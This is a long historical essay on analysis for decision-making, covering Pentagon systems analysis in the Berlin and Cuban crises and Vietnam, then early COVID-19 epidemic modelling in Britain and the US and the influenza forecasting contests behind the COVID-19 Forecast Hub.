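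The office served a new Planning, Programming and Budgeting System. Previously, each service had largely drawn up its own budget. In the new system's planning stage, officials decided what the armed forces had to be able to do. In the programming stage, they grouped forces by purpose rather than by service and projected the costs over several years. They put the Air Force's missiles and the Navy's missile submarines in the same group, for example, because both were meant to retaliate against a nuclear attack. In the budgeting stage, they turned the first year of the programme into a request to Congress.

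Acquisition Talk's *Solving defense problems with Sophomore economics* (2019) quotes an account of systems analysis as mainly a way to explore different assumptions, not to compute a single best solution. The mathematics was simple and relied on basic ideas such as marginal cost, the cost of one more unit. Suppose 400 missiles would destroy 75 of 100 targets, and another 400 would destroy only five more. Averaged over all 800, each missile looks useful, but the second 400 add very little. Enthoven joked that students learn this theory in their second year of university and start to believe it only after they have a doctorate. He and Henry Rowen, who had written R-266 with three others, had presented the approach to professional economists in *Defense Planning and Organization* (Enthoven and Rowen, 1961), written while both were at RAND.

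The Pentagon now had permanent analysts with a direct channel to the secretary of defense. But they had built their methods for decisions about forces that would enter service years later, and they scheduled their work around the budget.

### The missile gap

Standing analysis depends on the quality of its data, and in the late 1950s the data on Soviet missiles were poor. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American intelligence agencies predicted that it would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles, many more than the United States. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 presidential election. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, a new intelligence estimate put the number of Soviet launchers at 10 to 25, fewer than the United States had.

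The agencies could not see how many missiles Soviet factories had built, so they estimated how many the factories could build. The highest estimates came from the Air Force, whose budget stood to gain from them. RAND's analysts had noted in 1956 that intelligence agencies had underestimated Soviet progress on nuclear weapons, so anyone who corrected for that mistake would have made the missile gap look even bigger.

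The absence of a missile gap weakened only part of the case for protecting bombers. RAND had argued in 1956 that comparing the size of the two forces was irrelevant, because a few bombs could destroy a large force parked in the open. It had also assumed a weaker enemy than the intelligence agencies did. But its proposals for sheltering bombers from missiles relied on its forecast that the Soviet Union would have an intercontinental missile capability by 1960–61, and the threat turned out to be much smaller than planners had feared.

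Some officials had begun to think about a missile gap in the United States' favor before the September estimate. In July 1961 military and intelligence leaders presented Kennedy with plans for a pre-emptive strike, according to The American Prospect (1994), which published a record of the meeting. Some of them apparently believed that by late 1963 the United States would have a large enough lead in missiles for a first strike to succeed.

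### Berlin, 1961

The question became urgent that summer. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was threatening to end Western rights of access to Berlin, and in August East Germany began building the wall. If fighting over the city had led to nuclear war, Kennedy would have had one main plan, the Single Integrated Operational Plan for 1962, or SIOP-62. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) also reports estimates of 104 million dead in China and 2.3 million in Poland.

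One reason for such numbers was the certainty that planners demanded. For the first 200 aim points, they seem to have sought up to a 97% chance of destroying the target. If one weapon has a 70% chance of destroying its target, two have a 91% chance and three a 97% chance. The second weapon adds 21 percentage points and the third only six, the kind of diminishing return that Enthoven's staff looked for in budgets.

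Carl Kaysen, an economist on the White House staff, proposed an alternative that he had worked on with Rowen, by then a Pentagon official. On 5 September he sent a top-secret memorandum to General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military representative. *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), a summary that Taylor received two days later, describes an analysis of SIOP-62 and its limitations, and a possible substitute for the plan's opening attack. The substitute was a small, well-coordinated surprise strike on the Soviet forces that could reach the United States.

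The memorandum also went to General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Its ideas had a decade of work at RAND behind them, but Lemnitzer's colleagues don't seem to have known Kaysen, who brought them to the top of the government. In the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum for General Parker* (1961), dated 8 September, an officer explained that Kaysen was a Harvard professor who had spent the past month or so at the White House, "presumably" on a temporary basis, and was said to have considerable status and influence.

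On 13 September Kennedy received a briefing on the existing plan, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961). According to the National Security Archive, which drew on research by the journalist Fred Kaplan, he knew about the first-strike proposal but was more interested in ways to avoid using nuclear weapons. The crisis eased that autumn without a war, so he never had to choose between the plan and the proposal.

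It is hard to say whether the memorandum changed anything. Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964) covers the preparation of the next plan, SIOP-63, which gave the president more options and came into force in August 1962. But McNamara and others had also been pressing for more options, and the planners might have provided them without Kaysen.

RAND's own 1956 study also contained a strong argument against Kaysen's plan. It had warned that either side could protect its nuclear forces, so the United States could not be sure of destroying the Soviet force even if it struck first. The plan would work only if the Soviet Union had failed to protect its bombers and missiles and American intelligence knew where they all were. If a few escaped, they could kill millions of Americans. Analysts could estimate the odds, but they had no track record to persuade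 a president to rely on their estimates.

### Cuba, 1962

In the Cuban missile crisis, the most important capacity built beforehand belonged to the U.S. intelligence agencies. They had U-2 spy planes, trained photographic interpreters and technical documents on Soviet missiles from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the United States and Britain. They also had a board of experienced analysts, which wrongly judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba.

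In the summer of 1962 Soviet ships began to deliver much more military equipment to Cuba. The intelligence agencies assessed the build-up in a special estimate, printed in CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), which was approved faster than usual, on 19 September. They thought the Soviet Union valued Cuba mainly for political advantage. According to a cable catalogued as *Telegram 77871 from McCone, September 18*, the analysts had considered in detail whether the Soviet Union would send medium-range missiles to the island, and judged it unlikely because of the risk that the United States would intervene. Taking that risk would have required a radical change in Soviet policy, and the analysts saw no sign of one. John McCone, the CIA's director, suspected that they were wrong.

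In fact the missiles were already arriving. Sherman Kent, who had headed the board that drafted the estimate, defended it two years later in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (Kent, 1964). He argued that his analysts had reasoned sensibly from the evidence and that the mistake was Khrushchev's, since he had misjudged how the United States would react. Khrushchev did misjudge the reaction and had to take the missiles out, but a decision-maker needs to know what an opponent will do, even if it is a blunder. *The Perils of Analysis* (Smith, 2007) points out that Kent was well aware of many of the traps that catch analysts, and concludes that awareness is not enough.

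The analysts had also estimated likelihood, when officials needed to decide how hard to look. By the cost-loss rule, even a small chance of nuclear missiles in Cuba would have justified a great deal of reconnaissance. But officials worried that Soviet anti-aircraft missiles would shoot down a U-2, so they kept the planes away from the interior of western Cuba for several weeks. A flight on 14 October finally photographed the missile sites.

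From then on, the capacity built before the crisis worked very well. Interpreters identified the missiles on 15 October, and Kennedy heard the next morning. A few days later, the CIA's *Joint Evaluation of Soviet Missile Threat in Cuba* (1962) reported at least eight launchers and sixteen 1,020-nautical-mile missiles at two sites, and warned that officials must consider them operational. The document carries the codeword IRONBARK, which marked material from Penkovsky. The interpreters could recognise a missile site in a photograph of a Cuban field because they had spent years studying Soviet equipment, a skill they could not have learned in a week.

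Kennedy improvised the group that used this information. On 16 October he gathered officials and outside advisers, later called the Executive Committee of the National Security Council, or ExComm. They argued over air strikes, an invasion, a naval blockade and diplomacy. Kennedy leaned towards an air strike on the first day, but on 22 October he announced a blockade. Khrushchev agreed on 28 October to withdraw the missiles, and Kennedy secretly promised to remove American ones from Turkey.

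ExComm had almost a week to work in private because the Soviet government did not know that the Americans had found the missiles. Capacity built before the crisis made this possible. If the photo interpreters had taken another week to identify the missiles, more missiles would have been ready before the debate began.

There is little sign that systems analysis shaped the outcome. Intelligence staff produced both the September estimate and the October evaluation. Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst, later recalled serving on two of the working groups that supported ExComm, and McNamara was a leading member of ExComm itself. But they took part as individuals, and the choice of a blockade did not come from a study like R-266. RAND's older work on protecting bombers may have been more useful. During the crisis SAC kept B-52s in the air and scattered B-47s to other airfields so that a surprise attack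 could not destroy them all. In 1956 RAND had recommended preparing such airfields, although SAC might have prepared them without its advice.

### Vietnam and the argument over systems analysis

Vietnam gave the Office of Systems Analysis years in which to influence a war, and it achieved little. Its main critics disagree about why.

The armed services had objected to the office from the start. In 1963 Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cost/Effectiveness* argued that the services had collected and used the same facts for years, and called it ironic that McNamara's staff had learned their trade at RAND, which the Air Force had created. According to American Heritage, which interviewed Enthoven, he and his young colleagues made enemies partly through an occasional lack of tact. They were also trying to apply statistics to decisions that generals and politicians had usually made by intuition and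 bargaining.

Enthoven and Smith defended the office in *How much is enough?* (1971). Its most contested feature was the independence of its analysts, which they discuss in the chapter "Why Independent Analysts?" They argue that the services naturally want larger forces, so a secretary of defense needs advice from people whose careers do not depend on the answer. Without seeing the alternatives and the assumptions behind them, he can only accept what the services propose or cut it by some arbitrary amount. Time's reviewer found this broadly convincing and described the service chiefs' basic idea as "more of everything", but thought the book also showed that McNamara sometimes failed to run the Pentagon by reason and research.

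James Schlesinger, a RAND economist who later became secretary of defense, thought such arguments missed the point. In *Systems Analysis and the Political Process* (Schlesinger, 1967), he complained that Congress and others had given too much attention to whether weighing costs against gains was desirable in the abstract. He was more interested in what happened to the analysis in a highly political setting. R-266 had entered such a setting when it reached LeMay, and the office had a harder time in a war.

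Enthoven and Smith argued that the government had examined its strategy in Vietnam too little, in reply to critics who blamed the failure there on too much analysis. Their office, they wrote, had no role in the war before mid-1965 and was never closely involved in strategy afterwards. Commanders reported enemy dead, bombs dropped and villages secured, but no organisation in Washington had the job of finding out whether the strategy was working.

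Rosen's *Vietnam and the American Theory of Limited War* looks instead at ideas about limited war that a small group of civilian scholars, including Thomas Schelling, had developed in the 1950s. They saw limited war largely as a way to send signals to an opponent, and their concepts gave little guidance on how to fight in Vietnam. Rosen's criticism is compatible with Enthoven and Smith's defence, because the scholars who wrote about limited war and the staff who costed weapons were mostly different people, though RAND had employed some of both.

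Enthoven's staff eventually studied the strategy. In May 1967 he told McNamara that sending more troops would not wear the enemy down, because North Vietnamese and Viet Cong forces started most of the fighting and could limit their losses by choosing when to fight. McNamara was already losing faith in the war. By then more than 400,000 American troops were in Vietnam, and President Johnson sent more.

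## Epidemic modelling in the first months of COVID-19

When a new coronavirus began to spread in Wuhan, China, at the end of 2019, Britain already had a committee of epidemic modellers and a detailed simulation of how a respiratory virus might move through its population. The United States had many skilled modellers but no equivalent committee that regularly advised the president. At the end of March 2020, neither country had a reliable count of infections, and the White House was relying on a model that an institute in Seattle had built that month.

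### Britain's modellers and their first estimates

SPI-M, Britain's pandemic modelling group, was sometimes called the "peacetime modelling committee", according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Day 11 Transcript* (2023). In early 2020 the government activated an operational version, SPI-M-O, which reported to SAGE, the emergency scientific committee.

The committee included a research centre at Imperial College London with more than 150 staff and students. Its director, Neil Ferguson, had sat on every SAGE concerned with an infectious disease, and on SAGE's predecessor during the foot-and-mouth epidemic of 2001. *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2023) describes the centre's work at length. Ferguson has an interest in how people judge that work, but he cites emails and minutes from the time.

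The centre began work on 13 January, the day Thailand reported the first case outside China. Wuhan had reported only 41 cases by then. Few Wuhan residents fly abroad in a given week, so even a few cases abroad implied many more in the city. The team divided the number of cases found abroad by the probability that an infected resident would have taken an international flight. Three cases abroad gave an estimate of 1,700 in Wuhan (range 400 to 4,500), which implies a probability of about 1 in 570. The team needed little more than airline passenger numbers and the city's population, and published the result on 17 January.

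The infection fatality ratio, the share of all infected people who die, was harder to estimate because nobody was counting mild infections. Between 29 January and 8 February, 12 flights took foreigners home from Wuhan, and officials tested everyone on board, with or without symptoms. From these tests, Ferguson's team estimated that about 1% of people in Wuhan were infected at the peak, and that China was counting only one infection in 19. About 18% of the counted cases were dying, and 18% divided by 19 is a little under 1%. On 10 February the team published an estimate of 0.8–0.9%. Later studies of the first wave in England, using antibody surveys, mostly found ratios between 0.9% and 1.4%, depending partly on whether they included deaths in care homes.

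SAGE took until the end of February to accept 1% as a planning assumption and until 10 March to sign off the details. According to Ferguson, some participants doubted that a figure from China would apply to Britain, or thought it unwise to rely on one group's estimate. Officials then labelled the figure a "reasonable worst case", although Ferguson thought it was the most likely value. Because a worst case has no probability, nobody could compare it with a threshold for acting. Ferguson also suspects that the label led officials to expect something milder.

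The government's plans were also written for influenza. They aimed at mitigation, slowing an epidemic and lowering its peak while most people still catch the virus. The alternative was suppression, cutting contact between people until the reproduction number, R, the average number of people each infected person infects, falls below one and the epidemic shrinks. Ferguson could not recall any policymaker in Britain or the United States discussing long-term suppression of a pandemic before 2020.

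This inherited goal affected the timing of restrictions. Suppression works best when it starts as early as possible, but under mitigation planners want restrictions to coincide with the peak, so they can reasonably wait until about a month before it. Imperial's paper for SAGE on 25 February included measures strong enough to push R below 1, but noted that infections would return once the measures ended. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, worried about a second peak in winter, when hospitals are busiest. For the next two weeks, SAGE asked modellers for ways to flatten the curve.

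On 13 March Ferguson asked the National Health Service representatives at SAGE whether hospitals could cope with any of the mitigation scenarios. They said, for the first time on the record, that hospitals could not. The next day his team prepared slides comparing mitigation with suppression, and he believes ministers saw them on 15 March.

### How Imperial's simulation works

*Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), the best-known result of this work, appeared on 16 March, the day the government asked people to avoid unnecessary contact. It used a simulation, later named CovidSim, that Ferguson had developed in the mid-2000s to study influenza. The original version counted infections but not hospital beds or deaths, so the team added those between January and March.

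The program first builds an artificial population. It divides Great Britain into squares one kilometre across, fills them with people according to census data, and assigns each person to a household and, where appropriate, a school, university or workplace. It then introduces infections and follows their spread day by day. An infectious person can infect others at home, at school or work, or in the wider community, where the chance of contact falls with distance. Each setting accounts for about a third of infections.

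Some infected people in the simulation never develop symptoms, and the rest develop them after an average of 5.1 days. The program uses each person's age to set the chance of needing a hospital bed, needing intensive care and dying. Across the population, 4.4% of infected people go to hospital, 30% of those need intensive care, and 0.9% of infected people die. At the start, when nobody is immune, each infected person infects 2.4 others on average, a number epidemiologists call R0. The team also tried values from 2.0 to 2.6.

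The modellers tested each policy by changing how much contact simulated people had with each other. For social distancing of the whole population, they cut contacts outside home, school and work by 75%, cut contacts at work by 25%, and raised contacts at home by 25%. These numbers were mostly plausible guesses, because nobody had measured the effect of such policies on this virus.

If nobody changed their behaviour, which the report called unlikely, the simulation showed 81% of people catching the virus and about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. A much simpler calculation gives nearly the same answer. In a population that mixes evenly, the share z that an epidemic eventually infects satisfies

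z = 1 − e^(−R0 × z)

With R0 at 2.4, the share of people eventually infected (z) is about 88%. The simulation gave a lower share, 81%. If 81% of Britain's 65 million people were infected and 0.9% of them died, there would be about 470,000 deaths. The headline death estimate therefore depended mainly on R0 and the fatality ratio, and very little on how workplaces were simulated.

The model's detail was more useful for comparing policies. The best form of mitigation combined isolating people with symptoms, quarantining their households and distancing the over-70s. It halved projected deaths, to about 250,000, but patients would still have needed at least eight times as many intensive care beds as the country could provide. Ferguson and colleagues concluded that suppression was "the only viable strategy at the current time".

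They also simulated a policy that would start distancing and school closures when the weekly number of new COVID-19 patients in intensive care passed a set level, and pause them when it fell to a quarter of that level.

| Policy in Great Britain, R0 of 2.4 | Deaths over two years, trigger of 60 patients | Deaths over two years, trigger of 400 patients |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 510,000 | 510,000 |
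| Isolation, household quarantine and distancing | 85,000 | 98,000 |
| Isolation, distancing and school closures | 12,000 | 53,000 |
| All four measures | 8,700 | 39,000 |

With all four measures, waiting for the higher trigger multiplied deaths by about 4.5. The report advised acting before admissions to intensive care reached 200 a week. Admissions had passed 400 a week by 22 March, the day before the government ordered a lockdown, because the epidemic was further along than the modellers had realised.

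Several of the report's other assumptions turned out to be wrong. R0 in Britain was closer to 3, a smaller share of infected people needed hospital care, and patients spent less time in intensive care. The simulation also contained no care homes, where many people died. But deaths in the simulation are proportional to the fatality ratio, and Ferguson argues that hospitals would have been overwhelmed under mitigation even at a ratio of 0.3%. That conclusion looks sound. The figure of 510,000 deaths is harder to judge because it assumes that nobody would respond to the epidemic, and people did.

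### The dispute over the code

Imperial had not published the program when the report came out. On Twitter, Ferguson described it as thousands of lines of undocumented code that he had written more than 13 years earlier. Engineers from Microsoft and GitHub helped his team reorganise it, and the team released it at the end of April 2020. Programmers who read it complained that it had few tests and that two runs with identical settings could produce different results. Some newspaper critics concluded that Britain had locked down because of faulty software.

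Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at the University of Cambridge, then ran the released code. He reproduced the report's main tables, mostly to within 5%, and issued a certificate through CODECHECK, a scheme for verifying published computations. *CovidSim Report 9*, by Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon, provides the input files so that others can repeat the exercise. Eglen used the reorganised program, and his check could show only that the code produced the published numbers, not that they were realistic.

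Better evidence that the conclusions did not result from a programming error came from a separate, simpler model at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine. It tracked groups of people instead of individuals, and according to Ferguson it gave very similar results.

A more serious criticism was that the model could amplify uncertainty in its inputs. For *The impact of uncertainty on predictions of the CovidSim epidemiological code*, Edeling and colleagues (2021) ran the program many times with different inputs. They found that 19 of its 940 parameters affected the results most, and that uncertainty in these could grow up to threefold in the output. For example, 10% uncertainty in the inputs could lead to 30% uncertainty in predicted deaths. They also found that the model fitted the observed data poorly, and warned that varying its parameters would not reveal errors in its structure.

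Report 9 gave no such range for its predictions. Ferguson accepts that his team explored too few scenarios, and explains that each run needed a lot of computing time. A minister could compare half a million deaths with a quarter of a million without a precise interval, but needed one to judge which restrictions would be just enough to keep R below 1. A small error in the estimate of R0 could mean that an epidemic predicted to shrink would grow instead.

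### The Seattle model

American officials also knew of Imperial's estimate that 2.2 million people might die without action, but governors wanted to know when their own hospitals would fill up. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington, known for its estimates of the world's burden of disease, had begun building a model to help the university's hospitals plan for beds. On 26 March it published forecasts for every state, with the date of the peak and the number of beds and ventilators required. Officials presented the institute's projections at a White House briefing on 31 March, alongside their own estimate of 100,000 to 240,000 deaths.

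The first version of the model did not simulate infection at all. It fitted a curve to the cumulative number of deaths per person in each place:

D(t) = (p/2) × [1 + erf(α(t − β))]

Here D(t) is the cumulative death rate by day t, and erf is the error function, which rises from −1 to 1 in an S shape. The parameter p is the final death rate, β is the day on which deaths peak, and α controls how steeply the curve rises. IHME used deaths because confirmed case counts depended heavily on how many tests a state had.

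Most states had recorded few deaths by late March, so their own data were of little use for predicting when deaths would peak. IHME supplemented them with data from elsewhere, at first mainly from Wuhan, which had the only large outbreak that had clearly passed its peak. It adjusted the timing of the peak for the restrictions each state had introduced, and assumed that states without the full set would adopt the rest within a week and keep them in place. On that basis it predicted 81,114 American deaths over the next four months, with a 95% interval of 38,242 to 162,106.

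The model's curve was symmetric, so predicted deaths had to fall as fast as they rose, with half of them coming before the peak. If a state had lost 5,000 people by its worst day, the model predicted only 5,000 more deaths. Infections in Wuhan fell quickly after the city imposed a very strict lockdown, but American restrictions were looser and varied between states.

The fall was slow because an epidemic shrinks slowly when R is only just below 1. By Ferguson's figures, an epidemic doubles every five days if R0 is 2 and every 3.8 days if it is 2.6, so at 2.4 it doubles in a little over four days. If restrictions then reduce R to 0.9, each round of infection takes about six and a half days and is 10% smaller than the last, so infections take about six weeks to halve. In the United States, daily deaths climbed to about 2,000 within a few weeks in March and April, and were still well above 1,000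 in mid-May.

IHME's central forecast of US deaths fell to about 60,000 in April, as new data suggested an earlier peak. At the end of the month it forecast about 72,000 deaths by early August, but the country passed that number in the first week of May. On 4 May IHME switched to a hybrid method. It fitted a curve to recent deaths to estimate how fast the virus was spreading, then fed that estimate into a conventional transmission model, which moved people between four groups: susceptible, exposed, infectious and recovered. The new method could therefore show infections rising again when people began to move around more. The forecast nearly doubled overnight, to about 134,000.

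The death toll at the end of July was roughly 150,000, which was within the interval IHME had published in March. That interval was wide, with an upper bound about four times the lower. The daily forecasts understated their uncertainty more. Marchant and colleagues (2020) found in *Learning as we go* that the next day's deaths in a state fell outside the early model's 95% interval as much as 70% of the time, when the expected rate was about 5%.

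Britain's committee offered some protection against this kind of failure because several groups brought their models to the same meeting and had to explain why they disagreed. In the United States, officials could not easily compare models until April, when the COVID-19 Forecast Hub began collecting forecasts from many teams.

### Missing data in both countries

Even a more accurate epidemic curve would have needed better data. Britain mostly tested people who had symptoms and had recently been to a high-risk country. On 11 February, SAGE's minutes recorded eight confirmed cases, all infected overseas. Ferguson thought this count was uninformative and dangerously reassuring, because the testing rules made it almost impossible to find anyone infected in Britain. A scheme to test samples of patients with respiratory illness began only on 25 February, and within days it found infected people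 with no link to travel.

The modellers received their first detailed list of British cases on 6 March, and it contained only 116 of the 164 cases the government had announced. A list of 745 cases a week later gave the travel history of only 224, so the modellers could not tell how many people had caught the virus in Britain. Public Health England, the agency that collected the data, had a handful of people working on it 18 hours a day. Ferguson sent some of his own staff to help on 12 March, and their account alarmed him so much that he wrote to the agency's managers that evening.

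The health service had meanwhile started counting COVID-19 patients in every hospital each day for its own planning. Ferguson learned of this on 16 March and asked for access to the counts. They became the first reliable figures on how fast the epidemic was growing, and the modellers saw from them that it was well ahead of what they had assumed.

*Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), the public inquiry's report on government decisions, indicates how far public health had been neglected before the pandemic. Public Health England's budget for 2019/20 was £287 million, while the government later allocated £37 billion to a testing and contact-tracing service that it had to build during the pandemic. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, told the inquiry that the government should fund public health science as it funds an army, which must be ready even in peacetime.

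American data were worse in some respects. The first test kits from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, were faulty, and for most of February few other laboratories could test. In early March Robinson Meyer and Alexis Madrigal, journalists at *The Atlantic*, contacted every state and could confirm tests for fewer than 2,000 people in the whole country. They launched the COVID Tracking Project with Jeff Hammerbacher, a data scientist who had been keeping a similar tally.

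Volunteers for the COVID Tracking Project checked state health departments' websites every day and copied the numbers of tests, cases, hospital patients and deaths into a shared spreadsheet. They noted how each state defined its figures and graded the quality of its reporting. Journalists, researchers and federal agencies used the results because for months there was no complete official equivalent. The improvisation was impressive, but the volunteers could only collect what the states published, and some states counted tests while others counted people tested. In May 2020, reporters found that the CDC and several states were combining tests for current infection with antibody tests, which detect past infection, so their totals exaggerated how well the country was tracking the virus.

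*Epidemic tracking and forecasting* (Rosenfeld and Tibshirani, 2021) describes how ambiguous simple data labels could be. "Hospitalizations" could mean patients admitted that day or beds occupied. A death might be recorded in the county where the patient lived or, more often, the one where the patient died. When an office cleared a backlog, reported deaths jumped on a single day even though the epidemic had not changed, and the jump could appear as a trend in a model fitted to daily figures. The federal government ordered about 6,000 hospitals to report dozens of items each, but compliance was not nearly complete until December 2020.

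Rosenfeld and Tibshirani led one of two university centres that the CDC had chosen in 2019 to forecast influenza. When the pandemic began, they moved almost all of their group's effort from forecasting to data, building new indicators from insurance claims, internet searches and surveys of Facebook users. The United States had trained forecasters before the crisis, but one of its best groups spent the first year improvising a data feed.

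### What the British inquiry concluded

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its findings on these decisions in November 2025. Its *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* describes the response of the UK's four governments as "too little, too late". According to the summary, limited testing and poor surveillance hid how far the virus had spread, the health department gave misleading assurances, and the governments lacked urgency.

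The inquiry was less critical of the scientists. It found that SAGE gave high-quality advice at extreme speed, but that the government limited the value of this advice by not stating clearly what it wanted to achieve. Hallett also notes weaknesses in SAGE. The government had designed it for short emergencies, yet it met 105 times in two years. Its modellers and behavioural scientists also had no links with one another at first.

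Poor data explain why ministers were surprised in mid-March by how close the peak was, but not why so little preparation had taken place by then. Anyone could have projected hundreds of thousands of deaths without British test results, by multiplying the population by the February estimate of the fatality ratio. Ferguson urged officials to take that prospect seriously, but he did not strongly recommend suppression before 13 March. He thought that scientists should not choose policy, and he was unsure whether a country could sustain such restrictions until a vaccine arrived. Ministers had not said how many deaths they would accept, so SAGE kept refining a strategy that the government abandoned once it understood the consequences.

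The inquiry concluded that a mandatory lockdown should have begun a week earlier, and that about 23,000 fewer people would then have died in England by 1 July 2020. That figure came from modelling by Ferguson's own group, published in 2021 according to BBC News' *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths*. The inquiry calculated it from the model's 48% reduction in deaths. It also thought that earlier voluntary measures might have made a lockdown shorter or unnecessary.

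In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* criticised the inquiry's executive summary for claiming that modelling had "established" the figure of 23,000 deaths. The regulator had also learned from Ferguson that the model moved both the voluntary measures of 16 March and the lockdown of 23 March a week earlier. The figure was therefore an estimate of the combined effect of both changes, although the summary had implied that it was the effect of an earlier lockdown alone.

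The inquiry's secretary, Ben Connah, accepted in his reply (*Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*) that "established" was too definite. He said that the scientific paper had not made its assumption about voluntary measures clear, and that the finding on timing rested on all the evidence, not on one model. The academics Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accused the inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as historical fact (quoted in Johnston, 2026, *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*).

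Their criticism applies more to the precise number than to the general finding. Ferguson estimated that infections were doubling about every four days in mid-March. At that rate they multiply by 3.4 in a week, so acting a week earlier could plausibly have saved many thousands of lives. However, no model can show how many people would have stayed at home without an order.

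## From influenza forecasting contests to the COVID-19 Forecast Hub

In early 2020 the United States had about two dozen research teams that forecast influenza every winter for the CDC, but it had no committee like SPI-M. That March, one of those teams set up the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected predictions from many groups, combined them and scored them in public. The team launched the Hub within weeks largely because it reused what influenza forecasters had built over seven seasons.

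### Seven seasons of influenza forecasting

The CDC announced its first forecasting contest in November 2013, with a prize of $75,000. Contestants predicted when the influenza season would start and peak, how high the peak would be and how long the season would last. They had to use digital sources such as Twitter posts or Google searches. The CDC checked their forecasts against weekly reports from about 2,900 clinics and other outpatient providers, which recorded the share of visits for influenza-like illness (a fever with a cough or sore throat).

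The early forecasts were poor. *Results from the … 2013–2014 Influenza Season Challenge* (Biggerstaff, Alper and colleagues, 2016) reports that nine teams completed the contest, submitting 13 sets of forecasts. In the first round, due on 2 December, only one of the 13 came within a week of the true peak. The median forecast put the peak in late January, about a month too late, so most of these forecasts would have been little help to a hospital planning its Christmas staffing. By 30 January, 11 of the 13 had the peak right to within a week, but by then clinics' reports showed that it had passed.

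The CDC kept running the contest, later called FluSight, and changed it almost every year. *Applying infectious disease forecasting to public health* (Lutz, Huynh and colleagues, 2019) describes most of the changes.

| Season | What was new |
|---|---|
| 2013–14 | Common targets for all teams, and a panel of judges |
| 2014–15 | Forecasts for each of the next four weeks, and a numerical score |
| 2015–16 | A public website showing forecasts during the season |
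| 2017–18 | Trial forecasts for individual states and for hospital admissions |
| 2019–20 | Two university forecasting centres with CDC funding |

Teams submitted probabilities in a fixed format. For the peak week, a team might give 10% to the first week of January, 70% to the second and 20% to the third. The CDC took the logarithm of the probability the team had given to the actual outcome, and averaged these logarithms over many forecasts. It also counted probability placed on values close to the outcome, so near misses earned some credit. Bracher, Ray and colleagues point out in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2021) that this allowance made the score "improper", meaning that a team could sometimes expect to do better by reporting probabilities it did not believe. The CDC used that version until the 2018–19 season.

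The contests also gave early evidence for combining models. In 2015–16, eleven teams submitted 14 models, and the organisers averaged them into an ensemble. According to *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016*, the ensemble consistently did well and beat predictions based on historical trends. Teams that had entered earlier contests also tended to be more accurate, perhaps because practice helped or because weaker teams had dropped out.

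By 2018–19 the contest had 24 teams, according to the CDC's *FluSight* web page. State health officials had begun to join monthly meetings about the forecasts by then. In September 2019 the CDC chose Rosenfeld and Tibshirani's group at Carnegie Mellon and Nicholas Reich's laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst as its two forecasting centres. Reich's laboratory had worked on FluSight since 2015.

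### The switch to COVID-19

In March 2020 the CDC suspended the influenza contest before the season ended. Reich's laboratory founded the COVID-19 Forecast Hub the same month, according to the Hub's own account, and launched it on 6 April. For the first month, its staff downloaded forecasts that teams had posted on their own websites and converted them into a common format. On 27 April the Hub combined six models into its first regular ensemble, and the CDC published the result. From May, teams had to submit their forecasts to the Hub themselves.

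FluSight had supplied the Hub with people who knew how to run a shared forecasting project, much of the software, the habit of submitting in a standard format, and a working relationship with the CDC. Matthew Biggerstaff, who led the analysis of the first contest, later described the COVID-19 work as "built on the backbone of FluSight" (Biggerstaff, in *Connecting Forecasting Research to Decision-making Needs*). The relationship may have saved the most time, because academics unknown to the CDC would probably have struggled to get their forecasts onto an official website within a month.

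However, much of what the teams knew about influenza was of little use. Influenza-like illness became a poor target because COVID-19 causes similar symptoms and many people stopped going to clinics. The Hub's teams forecast deaths and hospital admissions instead, and added cases in July. Influenza forecasters could also search records going back to 1997 for a season that resembled the current one, but COVID-19 had no earlier seasons to compare.

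People's behaviour was much less stable too. Governments closed and reopened schools and businesses, and people changed their habits without being told to, some of them perhaps because of a forecast. Reich (2021), in *The computational science of infectious disease forecasting*, contrasts this with the weather, which does not respond to forecasts. A forecast of full hospitals may be useful because it persuades people to stay at home, and turn out to be wrong for the same reason.

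The Hub had to develop a new forecast format and adopt a different score. FluSight's teams had assigned probabilities to a fixed list of ranges, which was practical when everyone knew roughly how high influenza levels could go. Weekly COVID-19 deaths might be two in Vermont and thousands nationally, and in April nobody could say how far either number would rise.

The conversion was fast, but it came too late for the first big decisions. By 6 April, most states had already told residents to stay at home, and in many places deaths had stopped rising before the Hub had enough forecasts to evaluate. FluSight was partly meant to prepare forecasters for an influenza pandemic, so a plan for switching to another disease would have been a modest extension of that work.

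### How the Hub combined forecasts

*The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* (Cramer, Huang et al., 2022) describes the Hub's weekly routine. Teams submitted a file by Monday evening, and software checked its format and date, rejecting files more than two days old so that nobody could submit a forecast made with hindsight. It did not reject implausible numbers or inexperienced forecasters. The Hub then built the ensemble, sent everything to the CDC and published the results online on Tuesday morning. It kept every forecast, with a time stamp, in a public archive that held 92 million predictions from 110 models by May 2022.

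Teams described their uncertainty with quantiles, which are values that the outcome has a stated probability of not exceeding. If a model's 0.9 quantile for next week's deaths in Ohio is 400, the forecast is a 90% chance of 400 deaths or fewer. For deaths, teams submitted 23 quantiles, from 0.01 to 0.99, for each place and week. They submitted only seven for cases, because those forecasts covered more than 3,000 counties.

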